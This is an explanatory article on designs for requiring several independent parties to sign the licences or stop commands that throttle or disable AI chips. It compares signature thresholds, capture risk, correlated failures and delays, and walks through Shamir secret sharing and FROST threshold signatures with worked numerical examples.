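# Multi-party and threshold authorization for commands that disable or throttle AI chips

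## Remote commands to AI chips and the risk of a single signer

Multi-party authorization means that an action takes effect only once several independent people or institutions have approved it, as when a company cheque needs two directors' signatures. Some AI governance researchers want to apply this to AI chips, the processors used to train and run AI models. Under their proposals, an authority could slow these chips or switch them off remotely, but only if several parties signed the order, such as any three of five states. A rule that requires approval from any k of n parties is called a k-of-n threshold, and the parties who hold the keys are called signatories.

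No publicly known AI chip requires several parties to authorize a command that disables or throttles it. The evidence for this approach comes from designs, calculations, and experience with older systems that divide a dangerous power among several key holders. The simpler case, in which one party holds the only key, shows why someone might want the extra complication.

### Why chips are a point of control

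An AI chip (or accelerator) does a narrow range of arithmetic, mainly multiplying large tables of numbers, and does many of these calculations at once. Nvidia's H100, which many of the proposals use as their example, contains 80 billion transistors. Developers connect thousands of these chips in data centres. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives more than 100,000 H100s as an example of the scale at which the leading companies train models.

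AI chips are physical objects whose owners can keep other people from using them, whereas data and algorithms, the other main inputs to AI, are easy to copy and send abroad. The supply of AI chips also depends on very few companies. O'Gara and colleagues point to Nvidia in design, TSMC in fabrication, and ASML and a few others in manufacturing equipment. High-end data-centre AI chips made up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips produced as of 2023, so a rule about them need not affect phones or cars. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, adds that large training runs are hard to hide because they draw so much power, and that regulators can count the computation that goes into them. He also warns that this leverage depends on concentrated manufacturing and that governments have less and less time to use it.

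Governments currently control AI chips mostly at the point of sale. The United States generally forbids the sale of Nvidia's advanced chips to Chinese companies without an export licence. In November 2026 it extended its rules to data centres abroad that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese firms, and Nvidia reportedly stopped server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to Engadget's *NVIDIA reportedly halts AI chip shipments to Southeast Asia*. But nothing inside the chip checks for a licence, so smuggled chips still work.

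Remote oversight of AI chips after they are sold is mostly limited to monitoring. Nvidia now requires cloud companies in Southeast Asia to enrol their chips in a system that records each chip's location to be official partners, according to Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá rastrear sus chips a los socios de nube* (2026). But Nvidia's monitoring software cannot disable a chip, which Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, explains as a deliberate choice to head off worries about kill switches. Sharma (2026), in the newspaper opinion column *'Kill switch'*, knows of no widely documented case in which Nvidia, AMD or Intel has admitted to remotely disabling chips over an export violation. Remote control of AI chips by a government would therefore be new, whether one party or five held the key.

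### How a chip recognises an authorized message

Suppose a regulator wants to send an instruction to a chip at a remote site, over a network the regulator does not run. The chip can use a digital signature to tell whether the message came from the regulator.

The regulator first generates two linked numbers, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that it publishes. To sign a message, it runs a standard calculation on the message and the private key, and the result is the signature. Anyone who has the message, the signature and the public key can run a second calculation to check that the signer used the matching private key and that nobody has altered the message since. A forger cannot feasibly compute the private key from the public key with today's computers, though large quantum computers might break the common methods.

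The chip needs only the public key. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes wiring this key permanently into the circuit during manufacture. An attacker who takes the chip apart finds no secret, and an owner cannot quietly replace the regulator's public key with their own. The private key stays with the regulator, ideally inside a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that signs messages without revealing the key.

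*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes an earlier design that needs no new hardware. It stores the regulator's public key in the firmware, the low-level software that starts and runs the chip, and the chip accepts only firmware that its manufacturer has signed. This design would be much quicker to deploy, with a proof of concept estimated to take roughly three months. But it also makes the manufacturer's signing key worth stealing, because anyone who can sign firmware can change or remove the check on the regulator's signature.

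The message can be very short. In the firmware design, it holds the identity of one chip, a serial number for the message, and a usage allowance measured in clock cycles, the basic ticks of a processor. The chip checks that the identity is its own, that the serial number is higher than any it has used before, that the allowance is sensible, and that the signature is valid. Petrie's example grants 10<sup>15</sup> cycles, which is a little under a week of work at 1.7 billion cycles per second, a plausible speed for a data-centre chip.

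### Stop commands and operating licences

A message of this kind is an operating licence, a signed, time-limited permission without which the chip slows down or stops. The chip designs rely on licences rather than stop commands, which are signed messages instructing the chip to slow down or switch off. Most people probably think of a stop command when they hear "kill switch". The designs use licences because of who controls the connection to the chip.

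A chip's owner runs the building and the network that every command must pass through, and can block a stop command by filtering the traffic or unplugging the cable. A chip that never receives the command keeps working. Signing the command prevents forgery but doesn't guarantee delivery. A regulator would worry most about chips that sit in an unknown location, behind shielding, with no internet connection, and Petrie points out that there is no reliable way to send them an "off" signal.

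With a licence, blocking messages works against the owner, because the chip receives no renewal and its permission to run expires. To keep it running, the owner would have to produce a renewal, which requires the private key. Petrie compares this to a dead man's switch, the control on a train that applies the brakes when the driver lets go.

The owner's remaining option is to reuse an old licence. The embedded design prevents this by having circuits on the chip generate a nonce, a single-use random number, and send it to the authorizer through the owner. The authorizer signs a licence that is valid only for that number. When the licence comes back and passes the check, the circuit adds to a stored allowance, which each authorized operation reduces. When the allowance reaches zero, the circuit blocks a small step that the chip's computations depend on. The allowance also starts at zero whenever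 the chip powers on, so the owner cannot gain more operations by restarting it.

Licences are slower, though, because refusing to renew has no effect until the current licence runs out. The worst-case delay is therefore the licence lifetime, the time a chip may run on one licence. If every licence lasts a week and the expiry dates are spread evenly, half the chips are still running three and a half days after the authority stops signing. Owners could lengthen the delay by stockpiling licences, so Petrie suggests that regulators demand proof that a chip has used its earlier licences before they issue more.

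If licences lasted only an hour, a brief network outage could shut down a hospital's chips, because a chip stops when its licence isn't renewed, whether the authorizer refused renewal or the connection failed. Petrie therefore recommends lifetimes of days, which leaves time to repair the connection or carry licences in by hand. Hardware can also limit how short the lifetimes can be. The firmware design records used licences in memory that the chip can write only once, and Petrie guesses that existing chips have tens or hundreds of spare bits of it. With 100 bits, at one bit per licence, each licence would have to last about 18 days to cover five years of service.

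Other designs favour convenience more. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a tamper-protected processor that would sit beside the AI chip and enforce agreed rules on it. The processor would block the chip after a missed update. Updates might be due every three months, for example, although the rule-setters could shorten the interval when needed. A three-month interval is reasonable for routine maintenance but would be close to useless for responding to an emergency already under way.

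A chip whose licence expires can be throttled, meaning it keeps running at reduced performance, instead of being switched off. Ansari describes a scheme from a report by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, in which a chip with an expired licence falls back to 1% of its computational performance. A cluster of 100,000 chips would then do the work of 1,000, and a 90-day training run would take almost 25 years, while a small service on the same machines might keep running. Renewing the licence restores full speed, which makes a mistaken or malicious refusal easier to undo.

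Ansari reports that Kulp and colleagues compare their scheme to Intel On Demand, a commercial product that unlocks processor features under licence. Intel's product shows that chipmakers can build and sell processors with licence checks. It is weak evidence that such a check would withstand a determined attacker, because a state that has lost 99% of its computing power has far more reason to break the lock than a customer who wants an extra feature.

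### What a single key holder could do

Suppose state A holds the only signing key and its rival, state B, has 100,000 AI chips. A can disable B's chips without breaking into anything, by ignoring B's requests to renew their licences. When the current licences run out, the chips drop to 1% or stop. In the same week, A can sign unlimited licences for its own chips, so any restrictions the two states had agreed on no longer bind A. Capping the allowance in each licence would not help, because A could sign as many licences as it liked. The chips would accept all of these licences as valid, because they can check who signed a licence but not whether the signer had a good reason.

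A single key can also be stolen or destroyed. A thief who copied it could issue unlimited licences, and the off-switch would no longer restrain anyone who received them. If someone destroyed every copy, the chips would be permanently disabled. Petrie recommends hardware security modules, encrypted backups in several places, and different keys for different batches of chips. These are sensible precautions against outsiders, but they don't constrain state A, which holds the key legitimately.

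The remaining measure on Petrie's list is a quorum, in which several independent parties must cooperate to use the keys. He offers it as a defence against theft, as he did in the firmware paper, where he suggested that two thirds of the approved regulators might have to sign each licence. He leaves who should decide outside the scope of the later paper, but the quorum is the only one of these measures that also constrains the rightful holders. How far it constrains them depends on how many must sign, because requiring more signatures makes a licence harder to issue but also allows a smaller group to withhold it.

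Ansari considers the misuse of legitimate authority the main obstacle to remote disablement. He calls the principal objection "political, not technical" because whoever can disable chips remotely has leverage over every country that depends on them, and many states will refuse to accept that. Sharma describes a scenario in which export rules oblige a foreign chipmaker to switch off the processors in a working defence system, though his column cites no case of this happening. The fear still matters because a government that expects to be targeted will not buy the chips or will try to remove the mechanism. The shutdown powers debated in the United States in 2026 raise a similar fear domestically.

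### How far the idea has got

Ansari reviewed the published literature and graded 20 ways of governing AI through hardware on a four-step scale. The top grade, "currently deployable", is for mechanisms with working prototypes or products. "Near-term" mechanisms need engineering but no new research, and "requires R&D" covers plausible ideas without a working prototype. The bottom grade, "speculative", is for concepts with no clear path to implementation.

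He places hardware off-switches under "requires R&D". Multi-party control of training runs, in which a large run could start only after every required party had signed, he rates "speculative". He reports that no prototype exists, and he lists four open questions:

- how to manage the keys;
- what to do when a signatory does not respond;
- who chooses the signatories, and how;
- how much delay the approvals would add.

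The rating applies to permission to start a training run, which is narrower than permission to keep a chip running at all. He is hardly more encouraging about the latter, writing that designs requiring several jurisdictions to agree before anyone could disable a chip exist as concepts that nobody has worked out in detail. The question about unresponsive signatories also matters more for licences than for training runs, because a late signature would stop a chip in the middle of its work rather than delay the start of a run.

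Little seems to have changed since Ansari's review of April 2026. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a theoretical model for governing AI agents that appeared in August, lists a threshold of representatives as one possible holder of the key that signs chip licences, alongside a regulator or an escrow arrangement. No later prototype is publicly known, though a company or a government could have built one without publishing it.

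Because no working system exists, we can only compare designs and precedents from other fields. To assess the risk of capture, we ask how many signatories a single actor would have to control, bribe or rob to stop other people's chips or free its own, and whether it could bypass the signatures altogether. To assess speed, we ask how soon the chips would slow down in an emergency after someone sees the danger.

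## How a signature threshold divides the power to stop chips from the power to run them

Suppose five states each hold one signing key, and a chip runs only on an operating licence that at least three of them have signed. If two states refuse to sign a renewal, the other three can still renew the licence. If three refuse, the other two can't renew it, and the chip stops when its current licence expires. So any three states can keep the chip running by signing or stop it by refusing.

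If a licence needs signatures from m of n signatories, up to n − m of them can refuse without effect, because at least m others remain to sign. One more refusal stops the chips, so the blocking group, the smallest number of signatories whose refusal prevents an authorization, has n − m + 1 members. The number needed to run the chips and the number needed to stop them always add up to n + 1, so raising the threshold by one reduces the blocking group by one.

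The same relation appears in other fields. *Custody Protocols Using Bitcoin Vaults* (2020), which describes a design for storing cryptocurrency, states that funds requiring m of n keys survive the loss of up to n − m keys and the leak of up to m − 1. For services that run on many servers, Malkhi, Reiter and Wool's *The Load and Availability of Byzantine Quorum Systems* calls a blocking group a "transversal", a set that shares at least one server with every group large enough to act.

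To block a rule change that requires k of n votes, a state acting alone needs n − k + 1 votes. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, give the figure as n − k, which is one too few. If a change needs three of five votes, n − k is two, but two refusals leave three votes in favour and the change passes. The difference would matter in a negotiation where states hold several votes each. If changes need seven of ten votes, a state that settled for three would have no veto, because the others would hold exactly seven.

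### One signature, a majority or all

Petrie and colleagues mention three ways for a set of governments to share the licensing power: any one of them can sign, a majority must sign, or all must sign. With five signatories, the first rule sets m at 1, and stopping the chips takes 5 refusals. The majority rule sets m at 3 and takes 3 refusals, and the unanimity rule sets m at 5 and takes 1.

When one signature out of five is enough to license chips, four states cannot shut down any chip in the world that the fifth is willing to license. This would reassure a state that fears being cut off, but it also lets each signatory license its own chips indefinitely, even if the other four object. Licensing still works against smugglers and thieves, who have no signatory on their side, but it can't hold the signatories themselves to an agreement.

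When all five states must sign, no state can free its own chips without the others' consent, but any state can stop everyone's chips by not signing. In that respect the rule is worse than a single key, because five states instead of one could shut down their rivals' chips. To spare its own chips, though, a state would have to refuse its rivals' licences while still signing its own.

These results hold for licences but reverse for stop commands, because the chips keep running when nobody signs one. If a stop command needs all five signatures, one refusal is enough to keep the chips on. A system could also combine the two, for example by letting any one state renew licences and any three together order a stop. But an owner who blocked the stop order would still have a valid licence, and one friendly state could keep renewing it.

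Low thresholds also allow contradictory decisions. If two of five signatures are enough, states A and B can license a data centre that C, D and E want to close. With a threshold of three, any two groups large enough to sign a licence share at least one member. Malkhi and colleagues require this overlap in their definition of a quorum system, so one-of-five and two-of-five rules would not qualify.

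An overlap of one signatory doesn't protect against cheating by that signatory. Suppose C, D and E agree to refuse licences to that data centre, but C secretly signs with A and B. The chips keep running, and D and E may not find out. *Exploring Adaptive Byzantine Quorum Systems to Improve Latency in the WAN* (2026) gives the standard conditions for coping with faulty participants: any two groups must share at least one correct member, and at least one group must contain no faulty members. With five signatories and one possible cheat, a threshold of three fails the first condition because the only shared member may be the cheat. A threshold of four meets both conditions, since any two groups of four share at least three members and four honest signatories are left to sign. However, a threshold of four also lets any two signatories stop the chips by refusing to sign.

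### The chance that one actor captures enough signatories

In this illustration, one actor, the captor, tries to gain control of the five signatories by force, bribery or theft, and has a 0.1 probability of succeeding with each, independently of the others. That figure is invented and serves only to compare the thresholds. Nobody has measured such a probability for states that hold chip keys.

Under a three-of-five rule, the captor needs three signatories. There are ways to choose three out of five, ten in all, and each has a probability of 0.1<sup>3</sup> × 0.9<sup>2</sup>, or 0.00081, which makes 0.0081 together. Capturing exactly four adds 0.00045 and capturing all five adds 0.00001, for a total of 0.00856. The same sum for the other thresholds gives:

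| Signatures a licence needs | Refusals that stop the chips | Chance the captor can stop the chips | Chance the captor can keep them running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.00001 | 0.40951 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.00046 | 0.08146 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.00856 | 0.00856 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.08146 | 0.00046 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.40951 | 0.00001 |

The last column has the same values as the one before it, in reverse order. With a single key, both chances would be 0.1. The three-of-five rule makes each about twelve times smaller, while the one-of-five and five-of-five rules each make one chance tiny and the other about four times as large. A majority is therefore the safest choice for someone who fears both kinds of capture equally. Someone who thinks an escaped AI project is far worse than a wrongful shutdown might prefer four of five.

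Eyal (2021), in *On Cryptocurrency Wallet Design*, did the same kind of calculation for cryptocurrency. If a thief takes each of three keys with probability 0.1 and the owner needs any two of them, the owner loses control with probability 0.028. The probability is the same for three chip signatories with a two-signature rule. Eyal also found that, when theft is the only danger, adding a key to an odd number of keys does not improve security. This holds for chips too. With four signatories, two are enough either to issue a licence or to block one, whatever the threshold. The captor still needs only two but has four to choose from, so the chance of gaining at least one of the two powers rises from 0.028 to 0.052. A fifth signatory reduces it to 0.00856.

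Eyal distinguishes between keys that are lost, leaked and stolen, and the same distinction applies to chips. A state that loses its key can't sign, which brings the chips closer to stopping but doesn't help anyone issue an unauthorized licence. If a key leaks, so that both the state and a thief can use it, the thief is closer to issuing licences but can't stop the state from signing. Only a theft that also deprives the state of its key brings the thief closer to both stopping the chips and licensing them. Backup copies therefore make an accidental shutdown less likely but an unauthorized licence more likely, because any of the copies could be stolen.

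Ray and Saraswathi (2025), in *Optimal Threshold Signatures in Bitcoin*, went further and derived a formula for the best threshold. They write the threshold as a fraction τ = m/n and assume that the owner can gather enough keys with probability 1 − aτ²/2, and an attacker with probability 1 − bτ²/2. The numbers a and b describe how quickly each one's chances fall as the threshold rises. The threshold with the smallest expected loss is then

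τ* = √((b − a)/(ab)).

With a = 1 and b = 2.5, values that Ray and Saraswathi use for a graph, the result is about 0.77, or close to four of five. Under the formula, an owner whose keys are harder to steal should set a higher threshold, because each extra signature then hinders an attacker more and justifies more inconvenience to the owner.

I would not carry this result over to chips without changes.

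The attacker in the model wants the owner's money and gains nothing by locking the owner out. A hostile state may want to lock the owner out, and a higher threshold makes that easier. Ray and Saraswathi also treat two-of-three and four-of-six as equivalent because the fraction is the same, and they leave refining this simplification to future research. With the invented capture probability of 0.1, the captor could issue licences with probability 0.028 under two-of-three but only 0.0013 under four-of-six. The chance of being able to stop the chips falls much less, from 0.028 to 0.016. Under Petrie's suggested rule that two thirds of regulators must sign, both risks therefore depend on the number of regulators.

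### When one cause captures several signatories

These calculations assume that the captor's success with one state has no bearing on its success with the others. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a shared weakness, such as a hidden flaw in the device that stores their keys, gives the captor control of all five signatories at once. Otherwise, the captor has to capture them separately, as before. The chance of controlling three of five is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.00856, or about 5.8%, nearly seven times the earlier figure.

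Adding keys hardly helps here, and matters less than keeping the signatories independent. With five signatures required out of nine, the risk from separate captures drops below 0.1%, but the total risk is still 5.1%, and no number of keys can bring it below 5%. Part of the increase arises because each signatory now faces a higher total risk. But even if the separate risk shrinks so that each signatory's total risk stays at 10%, the chance that the captor controls three of five keys is 5.1%, six times the figure for independent signatories.

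In computer systems, too, the assumption that failures are independent is "rarely true", according to Nath, Yu and colleagues (2006). Their paper, *Subtleties in Tolerating Correlated Failures in Wide-area Storage Systems*, used records of real failures in three networks to test ways of storing data on many machines. On four occasions in the first half of 2004, more than 35 machines in PlanetLab, a research network, failed within a few minutes. Software bugs, attacks, overload and human error can all cause such failures.

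Nath and colleagues compared a system that splits data into 16 pieces, any eight of which are enough to recover it, with one that keeps four full copies. If failures were independent, data in the 16-piece system would be unavailable about 30 times less often than in the four-copy system. Under the real pattern of failures, it was unavailable 100 times more often. A calculation that leaves out shared causes of failure can therefore make a scheme with more parts look much more reliable when it is actually much less reliable. These figures are for machines and don't measure how often governments fall under common control.

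The 5% illustration is too simple because it only considers events that capture everyone. Nath and colleagues found that assuming a single size of failure could lead designers either to use 2.4 times the necessary resources or to miss their reliability target by a factor of 100. For chips under a three-of-five rule, an event that captures three signatories has the same effect as one that captures all five. If B and C always follow A's instructions, capturing A is enough, so the rule protects no better than a single key.

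Replacing lost keys quickly also helps less when the keys fail together. *Availability in Globally Distributed Storage Systems* (2010) modelled a storage scheme in which repairing machines 10% faster cut data unavailability by 19% if failures were independent. When the model included correlated failures, cutting repair time by 90% reduced unavailability by only 6%.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission looks for shared causes of failure by grouping components that are similar in mission, manufacturer, maintenance or environment. The designers of a chip authority could similarly check whether its signatories buy key-storage devices from the same company, employ the same contractors, belong to the same alliance or depend on the same state for their defence. Some cryptocurrency systems have had keys that seemed separate but were not.

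### How long a stop takes

Signatures also take time to collect. Suppose five states receive a request to sign a stop command, all agree, and each takes two hours on average to respond. Suppose also their response times are independent and exponentially distributed, so a state that hasn't answered yet is equally likely to answer in the next minute no matter how long it has already taken.

With five states working on the request, the first signature arrives after an average of 2/5 of an hour. Four states are then left, so the next signature takes another 2/4 of an hour, and the one after that 2/3. In general, if the average response time is T, the average wait for k of n signatures is

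T × (1/n + 1/(n − 1) + … + 1/(n − k + 1)).

This gives a wait of 0.4 hours for one signature out of five, 1.57 hours for three, and 4.57 hours for all five. Waiting for everyone takes almost three times as long as waiting for a majority, because the command has to wait for the slowest state to sign. The chance of a long delay differs even more. After four hours, a command that needs three signatures would still be incomplete in 2% of cases, compared with 52% for one that needs all five.

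Real governments would probably do worse than this. A request that arrives at night in one capital may wait until morning, and a crisis that slows one government may slow the others too. A state might also never answer, and then a command that needs all five signatures would never take effect.

Refusing licences stops chips on a different timescale, because each chip can run until its current licence expires. Suppose each licence lasts 24 hours and the expiry times are spread evenly over the day. Once the states stop signing, the average chip runs for another 12 hours and the last one for 24. The states also need time to decide. If a licence needs three of five signatures, renewals end when the third state begins to refuse, which takes 1.57 hours on average, so the average chip stops 13.57 hours after the alarm. If a licence needs all five signatures, one refusal is enough, and the average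 chip stops after 12.4 hours. If it needs only one, all five states must refuse, and the average chip stops after 16.57 hours.

The choice between these thresholds therefore changes the average by about four hours at most, while halving the licence lifetime would cut it by six. Designers who care about speed should look at the lifetime before how quickly states can sign. If a data centre's owner lets stop commands through, however, the chips could slow down as soon as the command had enough signatures, and the expiring licence would serve as a fallback.

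### Why shorter licences are riskier

The obvious remedy is to shorten the licences, but the states might also fail to renew one by accident. The table shows how a six-hour network failure that blocks all renewals would affect chips with licences of different lengths, assuming that expiry times are evenly spread and owners renew at the last moment.

| Licence lifetime | Average wait after a refusal | Longest wait | Chips that a six-hour outage stops |
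|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 1 hour | all |
| 24 hours | 12 hours | 24 hours | 25% |
| 7 days | 3.5 days | 7 days | 3.6% |

Halving the licence lifetime halves the wait for chips to stop in an emergency, but it also doubles the share of chips that a short outage stops, until the outage stops all of them. Early renewal involves the same trade-off. If owners of chips with 24-hour licences can renew six hours before expiry, a six-hour outage stops no chips. But if the states deliberately refuse to renew, each chip can run for another 6 to 30 hours, or 18 on average.

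Absent signatories cause the same problem, and how serious it is depends on the threshold. Suppose each state's signing service is down 1% of the time, independently of the others. If a licence needs all five signatures, renewals are impossible 4.9% of the time, or more than an hour a day. If it needs three, they are impossible about 0.001% of the time, or five minutes a year. Licences that last for days would keep chips running through most short gaps even if all five signatures were required, but licences that last an hour would not.

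A long absence also changes who holds power. If a war or a coup puts two of the five states out of reach, a three-of-five rule needs the signatures of all three that remain. Each of them can then stop the chips alone by refusing to sign. If one does, the others have one licence lifetime to replace the missing signatories or give in to its demands. Aarne and Petrie worry about such hostage-taking in their own scheme, and would let a majority of states extend the current rules when they can't all agree on new ones. Throttling the chips instead of stopping them would also make a refusal less damaging.

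Officials could not approve every renewal themselves. In his design for an embedded off-switch, Petrie estimates that a large system might use two billion licences a day, assuming a million chips, a thousand separate licence checks on each chip, and two licences per check per day. Computers would have to sign these licences automatically, and a state would refuse by instructing its computers to stop. People's response times would then matter only for the decision to refuse, since routine renewals would depend on the signing software. If all five states ran the same software, one faulty update could halt every signing service at once. With 24-hour licences, every chip would then stop within a day unless someone fixed the fault.

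## The cryptography that lets several parties issue one command

The simplest way for a chip to check a three-of-five rule is to count the valid signatures that states make with their own keys. Alternatively, the states can each hold a share of one key, and the chip checks a single signature exactly as it would if one regulator held the key. The choice matters most when a signatory fails to respond or a new state has to replace it.

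### Counting separate signatures

A multisignature is a set of separate signatures, each of which the chip checks against its signer's public key. For example, five states each generate a private key and send the matching public key to the chip's manufacturer, which stores all five public keys in the chip. To renew a licence, states A, B and D each sign the same message. The chip discards any signature that fails its check, counts the states with valid signatures, and accepts the licence if there are at least three. It has to count states rather than signatures, because otherwise A could renew the licence alone by signing three times.

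The states need to cooperate very little. A can sign in the morning and B in the evening. Each can use a hardware security module from a different supplier, which reduces the risk that one flaw exposes several keys. If D sends a faulty signature, E's can replace it without anyone having to start again.

The list of keys is harder to change. Suppose the manufacturer has wired the five keys permanently into the circuit and state E destroys its key. Licences then need three signatures from the four remaining states, so two refusals, rather than three, stop the chips. If a thief instead copies E's key, the thief can supply one of the three necessary signatures for as long as the chips last. A chip could accept updates to its list, but then anyone who can authorize an update can choose the signatories.

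### Splitting one key into shares

With secret sharing, the chip stores one public key and the states divide the private key among themselves. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) opens with a problem in which eleven scientists want to lock up documents so that any six of them can open the cabinet but no five can. With ordinary padlocks, they would need 462 locks, and each scientist would carry 252 keys. Shamir's scheme instead encodes the secret in a curve and gives each participant one point on it.

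Three points determine a quadratic curve, f(x) = a + bx + cx², just as two points determine a straight line. A trusted dealer sets a, the curve's value at x = 0, to the secret key and picks b and c at random. The dealer then gives each of the five states the curve's value at a different point. Any three states can combine their values to work out the whole curve, and therefore the key.

After each calculation, the dealer divides by a prime number, here 17, and keeps only the remainder. (Real keys use primes with dozens of digits.) Suppose the key is 11 and the random coefficients are 3 and 7, so that f(x) = 11 + 3x + 7x². For State A, f(1) = 21, so its share is 4. The shares of B, C, D and E are 11, 15, 16 and 14.

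A, B and C recover the key by computing 3·4 − 3·11 + 15 = −6, which counts as 11 because the two numbers differ by 17. The multipliers 3, −3 and 1 convert the values of any quadratic at 1, 2 and 3 into its value at 0. The multipliers depend on the group, and for A, C and E they are 4, 3 and 11.

Two shares reveal nothing about the key. If A and B combine their shares, they know only that the key is 12 − 33 + y, where y is C's share. Each of the 17 possible values of y gives a different key, and all of them are equally likely because the dealer chose the curve at random.

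Shamir also showed how to give people unequal weight. In his example, a company's president gets three values of the curve, each vice-president gets two, and every other executive gets one. With a threshold of three, the president can act alone. States that hold several votes each could divide a key the same way.

The scheme protects a key in storage, but using the key is riskier. Shamir describes a company whose executives carry their shares on magnetic cards. A signing machine reads any three cards, rebuilds the key, signs a cheque and destroys the key. He notes that the machine needs no protection against inspection, because it holds no secret between uses. It would still need protection against tampering, because anyone who altered it to keep a copy of the key could then sign alone. A machine that issued chip licences all day would have the key in memory almost constantly, so a thief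 could steal the key by breaking into that machine instead of collecting shares from three states.

### Signing without assembling the key

A threshold signature is one ordinary-looking signature that k holders of key shares produce jointly. The best-documented method is FROST, specified in RFC 9591, *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024). The signers use Shamir's shares of the key but never put them together.

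Before the states can sign, they need shares of a key. A dealer could hand them out, but it would know the whole key and would have to be trusted to delete it. Distributed key generation removes the dealer by having every state act as a dealer for a random number of its own. State A picks a quadratic that equals its number at 0, keeps the value at 1 and sends the values at 2, 3, 4 and 5 to the other states. The others do the same. Each state then adds up the five values it holds to get its share.

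This works because the sum of five quadratics is another quadratic. Its value at 0, the key, is the sum of the five random numbers. If those numbers were 2, 9, 5, 14 and 15, their sum would be 45, which leaves a remainder of 11. But no state reveals its number, so nobody can calculate the sum. Blockchain Commons, an organisation that publishes guides to FROST, notes that the full key never exists in a single place.

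A dishonest state could still send values that do not lie on one quadratic, which would leave the others with useless shares. To prevent this, each state publishes a disguised version of its coefficients. The disguise is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse with today's computers, and the disguised versions of two numbers add up to the disguised version of their sum. Recipients can therefore check their values against the disguised coefficients without learning the originals. The sum of the disguised random numbers is the group's public key, which goes into the chip.

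FROST produces Schnorr signatures, a standard type. A lone signer with secret key s picks a random nonce r and publishes R, a disguised version of r. The signer then computes a challenge c from R, the public key and the message, and calculates z = r + c·s. The signature is R and z. A chip checks the signature by disguising z the same way and comparing the result with R plus c times the public key. Because computing z takes only addition and multiplication, several states can each compute part of it.

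The participating states sign a command in two rounds. In the first, each state picks fresh nonces and sends disguised versions of them to a coordinator, a computer that passes messages along and holds no secrets. In the second, the coordinator sends every state the command and all the disguised nonces. Each state computes the challenge, multiplies it by its key share and by the multiplier for its place in the group, adds its nonces, and returns the result. The coordinator then adds up the results.

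Suppose A, B and C, with the same shares of 4, 11 and 15 and multipliers of 3, −3 and 1, choose the nonces 2, 5 and 6, and the challenge is 2. A returns 2 + 2·3·4 = 26, which leaves 9 when divided by 17. B returns 5 − 2·3·11 = −61, which leaves 7, and C returns 6 + 2·15 = 36, which leaves 2. These remainders add up to 18, which leaves 1. A lone signer with the key 11 and the nonce 13 (the sum of the three nonces) would compute 13 + 2·11 = 35, which also leaves 1. The chip gets the same signature either way, and each state's nonce hides its share from the others.

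The real protocol gives each state two nonces and combines them using a factor that depends on the message and on everyone's disguised nonces. Without this step, a dishonest state that took part in many signings at once could choose its nonces based on the others' and forge a signature. Chelsea Komlo and Ian Goldberg introduced FROST in 2020 and designed it to stop such attacks, which had worked against earlier schemes. Under a three-of-five rule, the coordinator and two corrupt states together cannot forge a signature.

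They can, however, ask the honest states to sign something harmful. Connolly and colleagues recommend that participants check each message before signing it. For chips, each state's server should therefore decide independently whether a licence is legitimate. If the servers signed whatever the coordinator sent, someone who hacked the coordinator could license any chip without capturing any state.

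Software faults can also undo the protection. For instance, a state may reveal its share if it reuses a nonce, if its random numbers are predictable, or if its calculations take different amounts of time for different secrets. Ordinary signatures have similar weaknesses, but programmers have more opportunities to make mistakes when a protocol has several rounds.

### When a signatory drops out or sends false data

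FROST needs every state in the chosen group to finish both rounds honestly. If B returned 8 instead of 7 in the example, the total would be 2 instead of 1, and the signature would fail. The coordinator can identify B by checking each state's result against the public key for that state's share, then start again with A, C and D. Silence is harder to handle because a refusal looks the same as a broken connection, so the states would have to agree on a time limit.

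These restarts could add hours if an official had to approve each response. If each state again takes two hours on average to respond, a multisignature, which uses the first three of the five responses, takes 1.57 hours on average. A coordinator that chose three states in advance would have to wait for the slowest of them, which would take 3.67 hours on average for the second round alone. If one of the three never answered, the coordinator would keep waiting until it gave up on that state.

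With five states, the coordinator can easily avoid this by starting a separate signing for each of the ten possible groups of three and using the first one to finish. Each state would belong to six groups and compute a result for each, using a different set of nonces each time. The average wait would fall back to 1.57 hours. This would not work with many signatories, since 19 signatories can form 92,378 groups of ten. For those cases, Connolly and colleagues point to ROAST, a protocol that runs on top of FROST and still produces a signature when some participants misbehave. The states could also have officials approve the command first, then have the servers run both signing rounds once three states were ready.

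The coordinator can also obstruct signing by not passing messages on. The states don't need a coordinator if each sends its messages to all the others. Obstruction by a coordinator is hardly a problem with a multisignature, because anyone can collect the signatures.

### Replacing signatories under a fixed public key

A threshold signature lets the states change their shares without changing the public key, which is a big advantage when that key is part of the chip's silicon. *Key Refresh*, a technical guide, describes the usual method, in which the states run distributed key generation again with each using 0 as its secret number, then add the resulting values to their old shares.

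In the example, suppose the new quadratics add up to 2x + x². The five shares change from 4, 11, 15, 16 and 14 to 7, 2, 13, 6 and 15. A, B and C can still combine theirs to get the key, since 3·7 − 3·2 + 13 = 28, which leaves a remainder of 11 when divided by 17. A thief who combined A's old share with the new shares of B and C would get 12 − 6 + 13 = 19, which leaves 2, the wrong key. To steal the key, the thief has to collect three shares from the same period.

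Changing the shares regularly can therefore make a large difference over a chip's life. Suppose, again using an invented figure, that a thief has a 10% chance each year of copying any given state's current share, independently of the others. If the shares never change, the thief has a 77% chance of holding at least three of the five after ten years. If the states replace their shares every year and delete the old ones, the thief's chance of getting at least three in the same year is about 8% over the decade.

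The states can also use this method to change the membership. To replace E with a new state F, the remaining members give F a share, update their own and give E nothing. The FROST software library *frost-core 3.0.0* lists removing participants and limiting the damage from theft as the two purposes of changing shares. According to Blockchain Commons' *Refreshing FROST Shares*, at least a threshold of members must take part, and some changes require all of them.

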